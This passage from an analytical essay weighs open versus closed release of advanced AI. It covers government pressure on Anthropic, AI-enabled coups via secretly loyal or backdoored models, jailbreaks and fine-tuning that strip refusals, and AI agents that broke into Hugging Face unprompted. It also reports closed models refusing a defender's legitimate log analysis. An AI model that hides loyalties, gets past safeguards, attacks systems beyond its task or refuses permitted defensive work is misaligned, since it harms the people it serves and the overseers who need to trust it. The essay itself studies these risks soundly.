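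The department had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority held that the department could reasonably fear the company would use the restrictions it builds into Claude to block authorised military work. The judges in the majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but thought only its actions mattered. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

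The majority's reasoning matters for AGI because trained refusals are the only safeguard that still works on a network the developer cannot see. If a government can lawfully exclude a company for building in these refusals, companies that want government contracts have a reason to leave them out.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would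 probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their defence work, but other federal agencies may still use it.

#### What the refusal changed

The military still had access to Claude immediately after the refusal. Hegseth's announcement required Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months. The military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

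By June, the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). In September, it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said on 20 November that it was not using Claude for war or supply chain work. So the refusal led to about eight months of disruption and a change of supplier.

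Whether changing suppliers also changed what the military may do depends on the new suppliers' terms. OpenAI says its contracts with the department ban mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If those bans are as strong as they sound, the department still didn't get everything it had asked Anthropic for. But the bans seem hard to reconcile with Hegseth's order that every contract allow any lawful use. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, reportedly told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement were "safety theater". Outsiders can't tell how strong the bans are, because they can't observe what the military does on classified networks.

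The dispute was about what the department might do with Claude in future, so we also can't tell from it whether the refusal prevented any abuse. But it produced a public record. If Claude had been an open-weight model, the department could have downloaded it and used it for surveillance without negotiating with anyone.

#### Who should decide?

Many people would not want Anthropic to have the final say either. AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues that a supplier embedded in military systems should not have a "private veto over lawful operations". In its view, the officials most accountable to the public should set the terms of war. Nobody elected Amodei, and a company with less defensible principles could use the same power to help one political party or protect its profits.

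The word "veto" exaggerates Anthropic's power, because the department had other suppliers and could easily get round a refusal. The term would fit much better if one company had the only AGI. But the government would then be most likely to override a refusal, because it would have no adequate substitute and so the strongest reason to compel the company to cooperate.

Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, so no court had to decide whether the Act can force a developer to remove safeguards. A developer that relies on being able to refuse therefore can't be sure the law would let it.

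### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an export order that led Anthropic to switch off its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone that month. Anthropic chose to cut off all users because it could not tell which were foreign. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order applied even to foreigners employed by Anthropic.

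The government was reportedly worried that users could get round the safeguards that limited Fable 5's help with finding software flaws. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that Anthropic described the problem as narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The government didn't publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) points out, so customers could not judge its reasons. The government authorised a release to specific trusted partners, then ended the licence requirement on 30 June, after 18 days. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the second letter.

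A government can therefore decide within a day who may use a closed model. That is useful if the model is dangerous in foreign hands, and a letter could not have switched off copies that people had already downloaded. But this power would also let a government deny an AGI to its critics, or restrict it to partners it trusts, while its own agencies continued to use it. Nothing in the published accounts of the June order suggests that this was the aim.

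The order shows that the government can stop a company from supplying a model, which is different from making the company help with surveillance. But a government that can shut down a company's best product has a strong bargaining position when it asks for something else.

### Rulers who no longer need people

A developer that could check the government could also abuse AGI, or its leaders could work with officials against everyone else. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI more capable than people would let a very small group, or even one person, seize power, including in an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen.

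Someone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers, police and officials to obey, or at least to stand aside. If AI systems do that work and follow only the leader's orders, the leader no longer depends on people who could refuse.

The head of an AI project could secretly train its systems to be loyal to him. Military robots trained this way might pass every security test, then carry out a coup after the army had deployed them. A secretly loyal AI that helped to build its successors could pass that loyalty on to them.

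A few people in a company or government might have sole use of systems that are better than everyone else at designing weapons, planning, persuading people and breaking into computers. They could use these systems to increase their power until nobody could resist them.

This argument concerns future systems, and nobody has staged such a coup. But surveillance already shows how AI can replace people. Suppose a country's 70 million inhabitants each send and receive about 1,500 words a day, or roughly 2,000 tokens. A clerk who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours can get through 80 people's messages. Reading everyone's would take 875,000 clerks, some of whom would object, leak or warn their friends. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens for its hosted Kimi K3. At that price, reading all the messages by machine would cost about $420,000 a day, or $153 million a year. A rich state could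 afford this now, although a model weaker than an AGI would make many mistakes.

The Microsoft case depended on intelligence sources telling The Guardian about Unit 8200's plans. An AGI running the surveillance would have replaced people like these, so there might have been no one to tell the newspaper.

The Pentagon's case against Anthropic rested partly on a fear of hidden loyalties. Michael warned in a memo that the department would have to operate a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Lin found no basis for thinking that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box AI. But the risk of hidden biases or backdoors remains for every supplier. A government that worries about its suppliers' hidden loyalties should expect citizens to worry about the loyalties of the government's own systems.

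Secrecy makes the last two dangers worse, because outsiders can neither inspect the system nor match it. Hibbard similarly warned in 2008 that the builders of a powerful AI might become corrupt. Bengio, a leading AI researcher, argues more broadly in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that no person, company or government should be able to abuse an AGI at everyone else's expense. He thinks the world would still lack the political institutions to prevent such abuse even if scientists learned how to control these systems.

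### Would publishing the AGI help?

Open release would do most to prevent exclusive access. If an AGI's weights were public, opposition parties, newspapers and courts could use it to analyse the government's plans or defend their own computers, and the government could not cut off their access by contacting the developer. Astral Codex Ten calls open weights the only way an AI can truly be its user's property, and compares people who have such a system to free farmers and those who don't to corporate serfs.

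But owning the same weights would not make citizens as powerful as the state. A rights group with $1 million a year would have less than 1% of the budget of the surveillance system above, and it would lack the messages, bank records and camera footage that a ministry can demand. Astral Codex Ten itself notes that people with an open-weight model can use it but can't improve on it as a leading laboratory could. A government with enough computing power could therefore improve the published AGI in secret and regain its exclusive advantage.

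Publication would help less with hidden loyalties. Thousands of researchers could test the weights, and some might find a loyalty that the developer's staff had missed or concealed. But a police ministry could retrain its copy to serve the president, and nobody outside the ministry would see the result. Inspection would protect the public only if someone could also confirm that the ministry was running the version the researchers had tested.

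Open release would make it easier for a government to replace the people who could refuse its orders. Any government with enough computers could use an AGI to read messages, write propaganda or command drones, with no supplier able to object. Developers that remained closed would also lose influence, because a ministry they turned away could download the published AGI. This is already partly true, since a ministry can use today's best open-weight models, which are a few months behind the best closed ones.

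These effects differ between countries. The United States government could probably use an American AGI even if it were unpublished, so publication would add little to what the government could do, and it would give American citizens a tool to counter it. In a country whose government could neither build nor steal an AGI, publication would give the police a powerful new tool. Citizens would have it too, but they would have fewer computers and no power to arrest anyone. Someone who fears the American government therefore has a better reason to want an open AGI than someone who fears a weaker dictatorship.

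### Checks that need no open release

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend giving several independent parties access to the most advanced systems, so that no small group has exclusive access. A developer could do this without publishing the weights. The three also want developers to set and enforce rules against misuse that bind their own leaders, and to have their systems audited for secret loyalties. They say that governments should oversee AI projects more closely, set rules for their own use of AI, and buy critical systems from several suppliers, and that no one person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

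#### Audits

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire an external auditor for model safety by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Their boards also aim to have an independent committee review compliance by the end of January. The published milestones focus on whether models behave as intended and stay out of systems they shouldn't enter. An auditor could look for hidden loyalties as part of that work. But the milestones don't cover how the government uses a model, and the administration that agreed to them is one of the parties that needs watching.

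An audit of government use would need records from inside the classified network. Claude Gov already gave each prompt a risk score that Anthropic couldn't see. An inspector with security clearance, reporting to the legislature, could review such scores and ask to see the riskiest prompts. This could be done without publishing the model or letting a private company read military secrets. However, the inspector would need to be sure that officials had not switched off the monitoring or moved the work to another system.

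#### Courts and legislatures

Legislators and judges also need their own AI to check a government that has an AGI. In August 2025, Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, announced an agreement to supply Claude to all three branches. In February 2026, on the day of Trump's order, the agency suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform. Congress and the courts would be safer with their own computers and their own contracts, which the president could not cancel.

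Oversight bodies would also have to use their powers. American law required Hegseth to tell congressional committees what less drastic measures he had considered before he designated Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that his six identical letters didn't discuss any, and the committees did not ask for more. The court examined his decision only because a wealthy company sued him. People under secret surveillance usually don't know they have a reason to sue.

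#### Several suppliers

Buying from several suppliers guards against a hidden loyalty in any one of them, but it also helps a government find one that will agree to an improper request. Suppose each supplier has a 10% chance of being secretly loyal to a plotter, and a 50% chance of refusing an improper request. With one supplier, the plotter has a 10% chance of controlling the military's AI, and half of improper requests fail. If the military instead splits its systems equally among three independent suppliers, and the plotter needs two of them, his chance falls to 2.8%. But an improper request now fails only if all three refuse, which happens 12.5% of the time.

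These percentages are invented, and real suppliers wouldn't be fully independent, since they hire from one another and may rent the same data centres. A law that imposed the same limits on every supplier would remove most of the conflict. A ban on mass surveillance would then apply whichever company the government used, and would also cover a model it had downloaded. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses, though AI laws often exempt the military.

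Legislators would have to limit how the government uses AGI before AGI lets it rule without much human help. Today a president who ignored those limits would still need officials, engineers and soldiers to cooperate, and some might refuse.

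## Does open release help criminals, terrorists and lone attackers?

A government can often get round a developer that keeps its model closed. Criminals, terrorists and lone attackers have fewer ways to do so, because they can't order a company to cooperate and few of them could steal the weights of a leading model. A closed developer's safeguards should therefore work better against them than against a state, so an open release gives up more protection in their case.

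### What a developer gives up

Developers of closed models do catch people who misuse them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude to develop guidance software for a rocket and carried out a live field test. Anthropic banned every account it could link to the cell and has since introduced new classifiers, programs that screen requests, for work on explosives and weapons. In a separate study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, leaving out those with too little detail to study. If the cell had run an open model on its own computers, the developer could not have banned it and would probably never have known the cell existed.

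Monitoring also misses a lot of misuse. One Iranian user broke his malware projects into pieces that looked like ordinary web development. Claude refused nine out of ten of his openly malicious requests but did less well against the pieces. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, stole a company's keys to AI services and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, presumably while appearing to the AI provider to be a paying customer.

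A company that bans a user can't shut down a system the user runs elsewhere. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a telephone surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, but the platform ran on a local model. Anthropic's ban ended Claude's help with the design but didn't affect the platform. A criminal gang could also use a hosted model to design a system and a local model to run it.

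In the earlier invented estimate, small groups had a 0.2 chance of using a closed AGI without effective safeguards. These cases suggest 0.2 may be too low for patient criminals. If the chance were 0.4, open release would add 8 units of expected harm from small groups instead of 12.

A downloaded model still has refusals trained into it, but these are easy to remove. Casper and colleagues write that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that people have already altered thousands of open text models to remove them. CBS News found more than 8,000 entries on Hugging Face under the usual name for such copies, though many are presumably variants of the same few models.

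Some attackers can get dangerous instructions from a model without altering it. Mindgard, a company that sells AI security, took a week to get past the refusals of Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 by chatting with it, after which the model produced instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. CBS News does not report whether anyone checked that the instructions would work.

For a lone attacker, the cost of running a large model is a bigger obstacle than its refusals, but people can share that cost. Runpod's server for Kimi K3 can handle 16 conversations at once. A criminal who rented it and sold access to all 16 could break even by charging each customer about $4.50 an hour. The customers wouldn't need skill or savings. Police could infiltrate such a business or seize its records, but Moonshot, the model's developer, could not shut it down.

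### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how much a skilled attacker could do with the model by retraining it to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Other developers had usually reported how often their released model refused harmful requests, which is little guide to the risk from a model that attackers can retrain.

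They assumed an attacker who had expert staff and perhaps millions of dollars for computing, but who could not train such a model from scratch. That describes a rich criminal organisation or a small state better than a lone attacker. Their results are therefore closer to the most that weaker attackers could get from the model than to what such attackers would typically get.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, but it kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and answer expert questions, including questions about errors in laboratory instructions. They compared it with a non-refusing version of o3, a leading closed OpenAI model of the time.

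The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the four main biology tests and did worse on the other three. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run further tests. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 on these and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory instructions.

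Hacking training on 264 puzzles from security competitions hardly raised the model's score on harder, professional puzzles. Every model the researchers tested, including o3, scored zero in simulated computer networks unless they gave it hints. Most of the failures had little to do with hacking; the model wasted time on slow commands, for instance, or gave up too early on approaches that were working. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker might make that many tries in private while searching published code for flaws, but so many tries would be conspicuous on a victim's live system.

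OpenAI calls a model's biological capability "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the retrained model did not reach "High" in biology or hacking, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. OpenAI gave gpt-oss dangerous training that it did not give the other models, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) concluded in the ICLR conference version of their paper that the net new harm from the release was limited.

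That conclusion seems reasonable for August 2025. OpenAI was judging its own product, though SecureBio's tests provided a partial outside check. The researchers admitted that an attacker with more training data or better tools might get more out of the model than they had. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that the approach relies on "a moving target". They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without publishing comparable tests.

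### Why the result does not cover later models

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3 and with the open models of mid-2025. Developers have since published much stronger open models. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that Z.AI's GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, was similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

In July 2025, OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed model, as "High" in biology. An open model with the general ability of GPT-5.2 may well have passed that level, although a general score doesn't measure how much it would help someone make a pathogen. The finding that gpt-oss added little doesn't justify a later release, which might add a lot. Wallace and colleagues warned that small additions can build up over a series of open releases, and they advised developers to consider a model's total risk as well.

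SaferAI, a non-profit, recently tested the safeguards of GLM-5.2, an open model. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which relays a TechCrunch report, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology (work that can serve both medicine and weapons). Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. SaferAI estimated that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in ability on such tasks.

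Part of this contrast comes from the two companies' choices. Z.AI could have trained GLM-5.2 to refuse harmful requests, and a closed developer could fail to train its model to do so. The research group FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's refusals on many subjects) in two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The developers of those models can at least fix the weaknesses. Users could soon have removed any refusals from GLM-5.2, so releasing it without them made it more convenient for attackers but probably not much more dangerous.

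A model that never refuses may still fail at the task. The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.2 a set of long, multi-stage attacks, and it completed none of them. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* says the model often managed the reconnaissance or an early break-in but then failed to carry the attack through. Someone with hacking experience could take over at that point, but a beginner might be stuck.

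Z.AI was more careful with its next model, GLM-5.3. In August 2026 it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A delay like this can give a developer time to find problems while it can still decide not to publish, but two weeks is short, and the ShinyHunters affiliate used one stolen key for longer than that.

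### Can a chatbot teach laboratory work?

Tests of a model's knowledge do not show whether an untrained person could use that knowledge in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of this question. The trial gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory in Massachusetts. Half could use the internet but not AI tools, and the other half could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These models ran without the companies' safety classifiers, so the trial fairly approximates access to an open model of the same strength.

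The participants worked alone, using a harmless virus, on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). That difference could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did better on smaller measures. 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they got further through most of the individual steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results after the trial and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have reduced people's chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them.

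The trial was too small to settle whether AI helps novices make viruses, because so few people completed the core sequence. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete it. At the lower rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

The result is evidence against the idea that chatbots had turned beginners into virologists by the summer of 2025. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and beginners could not always tell. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. In Righetti's main scenario, described earlier, an AI coach raises the number of people able to engineer a virus elevenfold. For the core sequence in this trial, the pooled estimate was about 1.3-fold, with an upper limit of about 2.4. The two figures measure different things,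 but the models in the trial clearly helped much less than the one in the scenario.

A real attacker would also have a harder time than the volunteers did. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project. A terrorist would have to set up a laboratory, get the supplies and carry out all the steps without attracting attention.

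Other features of the trial probably made AI look less useful than it could be. The participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. The models are now more than a year old. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues suggest this may be why experts seem to gain more from AI than their novices did. A terrorist group that recruited one competent biologist might therefore benefit more from an open model than a large number of amateurs would.

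An AGI would make fewer mistakes than 2025 models and could watch a beginner's work through a camera. It might remove most of the errors that held the volunteers back, though the physical steps could still stop many people.

### Why most known cases involve closed models

Most documented criminal use of AI has involved closed models, according to *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September 2026 commentary from RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. Its examples include malware development and stolen passwords, both from an Anthropic analysis, and a Cambodian scam network that used ChatGPT for romance and investment fraud.

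Those two cases came to light because Anthropic and OpenAI could examine how their own customers used their models. Moonshot and Z.AI cannot see how people use private copies of theirs. Suppose investigators learn of 20% of the misuse of closed models but only 1% of the misuse of open ones, and the public record holds 90 cases with closed models and ten with open ones. The true numbers would then be 450 and 1,000. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show that misuse of open models could be more common even if most recorded cases involve closed ones.

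Criminals may also prefer closed models. A subscription is cheap, needs no server and often gives access to a better system. Someone with a stolen API key pays nothing. A gang that can keep getting new accounts has little reason to set up its own model until bans become a serious nuisance. CopyCop, the Russian propaganda network, eventually moved from OpenAI's service to its own servers, and more criminals would probably do the same if closed developers got better at catching them.

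Casper and colleagues report that altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual abuse images of children. Investigators can find these images wherever they circulate, even if the model ran on a private computer. So open models feature much more prominently when the evidence of a crime does not depend on a developer's logs. They also suit this crime unusually well, because image models are small enough to run at home.

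#### The biological cases at Anthropic

Anthropic's September 2026 report shows how much depends on those logs. It includes five cases in which researchers used Claude for advanced biology that could help develop biological weapons, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. In one, someone asked Claude to support work on making a virus more harmful, according to a news report carried by WDBO. McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that users got round Anthropic's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research.

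The cautious wording "could help" is justified, because scientists sometimes make viruses more dangerous to study how epidemics start, and the published cases don't establish that anyone meant to build a weapon. Anthropic also benefits from stories about the value of monitoring, since it argues against treating open models as safe. But it could not have found these cases if the same people had used an open model on their own computers.

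All five cases involved researchers, which fits the laboratory trial's suggestion that trained people can get more out of these models than beginners can. Another possible explanation is that monitoring teams find a scientist's requests easier to recognise as dangerous.

Terrorist use is even harder to count. The public often learns of it only when prosecutors describe a suspect's conversations in court, months or years later. If the suspect ran the model on their own computer, no company has an account to report, although police may find the conversations if they seize the computer.

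#### What criminals gain in hacking

The evidence that AI helps small groups is stronger for hacking than for biology. One ShinyHunters affiliate collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. Anthropic concludes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* instead uses the heading "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". Both may be right, because an attack that once needed a skilled team is a new danger when one person can run it every day, even if defenders already know the method.

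Anthropic says the hackers in its report used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its stronger Fable or Mythos models. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, though Irregular found it less reliable. A gang that Anthropic banned this year could therefore probably have carried on with a free model, somewhat less efficiently. A ban in early 2025 would have set it back much more. AISI estimates that open models are months behind closed ones, which limits how long a ban can keep a given ability from attackers.

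### Safeguards that might survive release

Removing dangerous material from the training data, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, may survive release better than refusals do.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering dangerous biology out of training data. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. The stricter filter used a list of keywords to find documents that might concern dangerous biology and removed them all, which was 8 or 9% of the documents. A gentler version used a small AI model to keep some of the harmless ones in the last part of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the models.

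The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two sets of questions about such biology, and their general knowledge was not noticeably worse. To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of material that had been filtered out, over 10,000 steps. The models still resisted substantially, whereas earlier methods of making a model resist tampering usually fail within a few hundred steps.

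Those 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two chips, so an attacker could easily afford the computing. O'Brien and colleagues think that collecting good material would be harder. The harmless stand-in they used and its test questions had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make, and real weapons knowledge would presumably be harder to gather. That difficulty might stop an individual, but it wouldn't stop a state. It would also have to stop everyone, since one person who restored the knowledge could publish the result for others.

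A simpler way round the filter was to give the model a text containing the answer, which a filtered model could use about as well as an ordinary one. The researchers also tried circuit breaking, extra training that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen subjects. It stopped the models from using the text, but further training, even on harmless articles, soon undid it. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right text could also read it without a model's help.

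How the training data is filtered also matters. For gpt-oss, OpenAI removed about half the documents from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the same cut, and found no clear difference in biology. A model trained on half as many documents about a subject may still learn most of the same facts. O'Brien and colleagues trained some models on false documents about dangerous biology, but this often raised the models' scores instead of lowering them.

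The models were also tiny by current standards. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters, and a larger model may learn a fact from fewer mentions. The tests used multiple-choice questions and similar exercises, so they did not measure how much a model would help someone in a laboratory.

#### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works for precise knowledge that a model learns from a small share of its training documents. Much dangerous biological knowledge is of this kind. A model can write good code, translate contracts and explain ordinary medicine without knowing how to make a virus spread more easily.

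Hacking skill is harder to separate from ordinary programming skill. A model needs to understand how a program works both to find a flaw in it and to fix that flaw. Removing everything that teaches this would ruin the model as a programmer. In the gpt-oss study, the model failed at hacking mostly because it planned and used tools poorly. A developer who fixes those weaknesses for ordinary customers also makes the model better at hacking. Moonshot's cuts to K3.1 Pro accordingly had little effect on its hacking score.

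So a developer that carefully filters training data might keep an open model from helping a beginner much with biological weapons, at least for a while, but would find it far harder to keep the same model from helping an extortion gang. Casper and colleagues leave open whether models can work out dangerous abilities from data that looks harmless. An AGI would be the hardest case for filtering, because it would be good at learning from what its user gave it and at reasoning from ordinary science to the facts that had been removed. With today's models, a beginner who finds the right papers may still not understand them. An AGI could read them, explain them and identify what was missing, so filtering might delay attackers only until they found the papers.

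## Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

Refusals and filtered training data can only slow down a determined person who has the weights. Publishing a model might still reduce harm if it helped defenders more than attackers. Hibbard's hope that good AIs would restrain bad ones depends on defenders gaining more, and in July 2026 much of the American technology industry made a similar claim.

### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

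After Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, US officials reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. An open letter dated 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, argued against restrictions. NVIDIA's copy of the letter lists 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August. Microsoft's longer list includes Google, OpenAI and Amazon, but not Anthropic.

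The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, and that modified copies are hard to trace. They still argue that a ban would be a mistake, because attackers use advanced AI and "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities". They say open models let many teams find and repair flaws, while relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They cite the history of open-source software but give no measurements. Their argument shows that defenders need good models, but not that defenders gain more from publication than attackers do.

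Many signatories would also profit from open models. NVIDIA and Dell sell the hardware to run them, Hugging Face distributes them, and Meta and Mistral have published their own. Google and OpenAI depend on selling access to closed models, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out, so their signatures are more surprising. But the letter committed them to very little. On 17 August, about three weeks after OpenAI signed, its president published a warning about open models with hacking skills close to those of the leading models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

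Amodei replied to the letter on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website. He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good, and agreed that open weights widen access and give customers more control. But he did not accept that broad access necessarily favours defenders, and thought the opposite "at least as likely". In biology, for example, he said a sufficiently capable model might let people quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case.

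Amodei wanted testing to be mandatory before the release of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Such tests could show what a model can help an attacker do, but not how quickly the rest of the world would build defences.

Anthropic has a commercial interest because it sells closed models. Critics accused it of trying to shield that business from competition, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The investor David Sacks went further, saying Amodei was using fear of AI to win regulation that only Anthropic could easily comply with (Fortune, 2026). Amodei's proposal counts against that charge because it would exempt less capable models and cover Anthropic's own. But a failed test would hurt an open developer more, because a closed one could add filters and monitoring and try again.

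### How Hugging Face investigated a break-in

Over a weekend in July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. A malicious dataset made the company's data-processing machines run the agents' code. The agents then collected login credentials and moved through several internal systems. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI later said a combination of its own models had driven the attack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model. Apparently nobody ordered the attack, so it doesn't count as misuse, but the investigators had to do much the same work as after a criminal break-in.

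The company had a log of more than 17,000 of the agents' actions. It first tried to analyse the log with closed models, but the log was full of real attack commands, so the developers' safeguards blocked the requests. The company later said that Anthropic's Opus and Fable models had refused a large part of the work. After these refusals, it ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company's network.

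The case shows that a closed model's safeguards can hinder a legitimate defender in an emergency, and that the defender can use an open model instead. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. It adds that this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

One case can't show that open models help defenders more than attackers, who can download GLM-5.2 too. Hugging Face also had servers and expert staff that a small hospital would lack. The developer of a closed model could have solved the problem by checking Hugging Face's identity in advance and relaxing the filters for its investigators. The case also weakens the letter's claim that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', because GLM-5.2 was good enough to analyse the log despite being months behind the leading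 closed models.

### Software patches and vaccines

Defenders benefit most from a release if they can make a defence quickly, deploy it widely and survive an occasional failure. All three are easier in computer security than in biology.

Programmers can patch software quickly, but a published patch shows attackers where the flaw is, and they can exploit it until people install the patch. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes its fixes as source code before they reach users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could take advantage of that delay.

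The model succeeded against all six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. In each case, it used published fixes to build a web page that could steal files from a visitor's computer. The researchers allowed the model up to 48 hours. A successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, though they had spent more than $100,000 on preparation and testing. A similar effort against Google's Chrome failed.

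The attacks on the latest Firefox versions needed a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so their work with an open model also helped defenders. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week, and developers can keep fixes private until release. But many computers run old software that nobody updates, and their owners would remain exposed.

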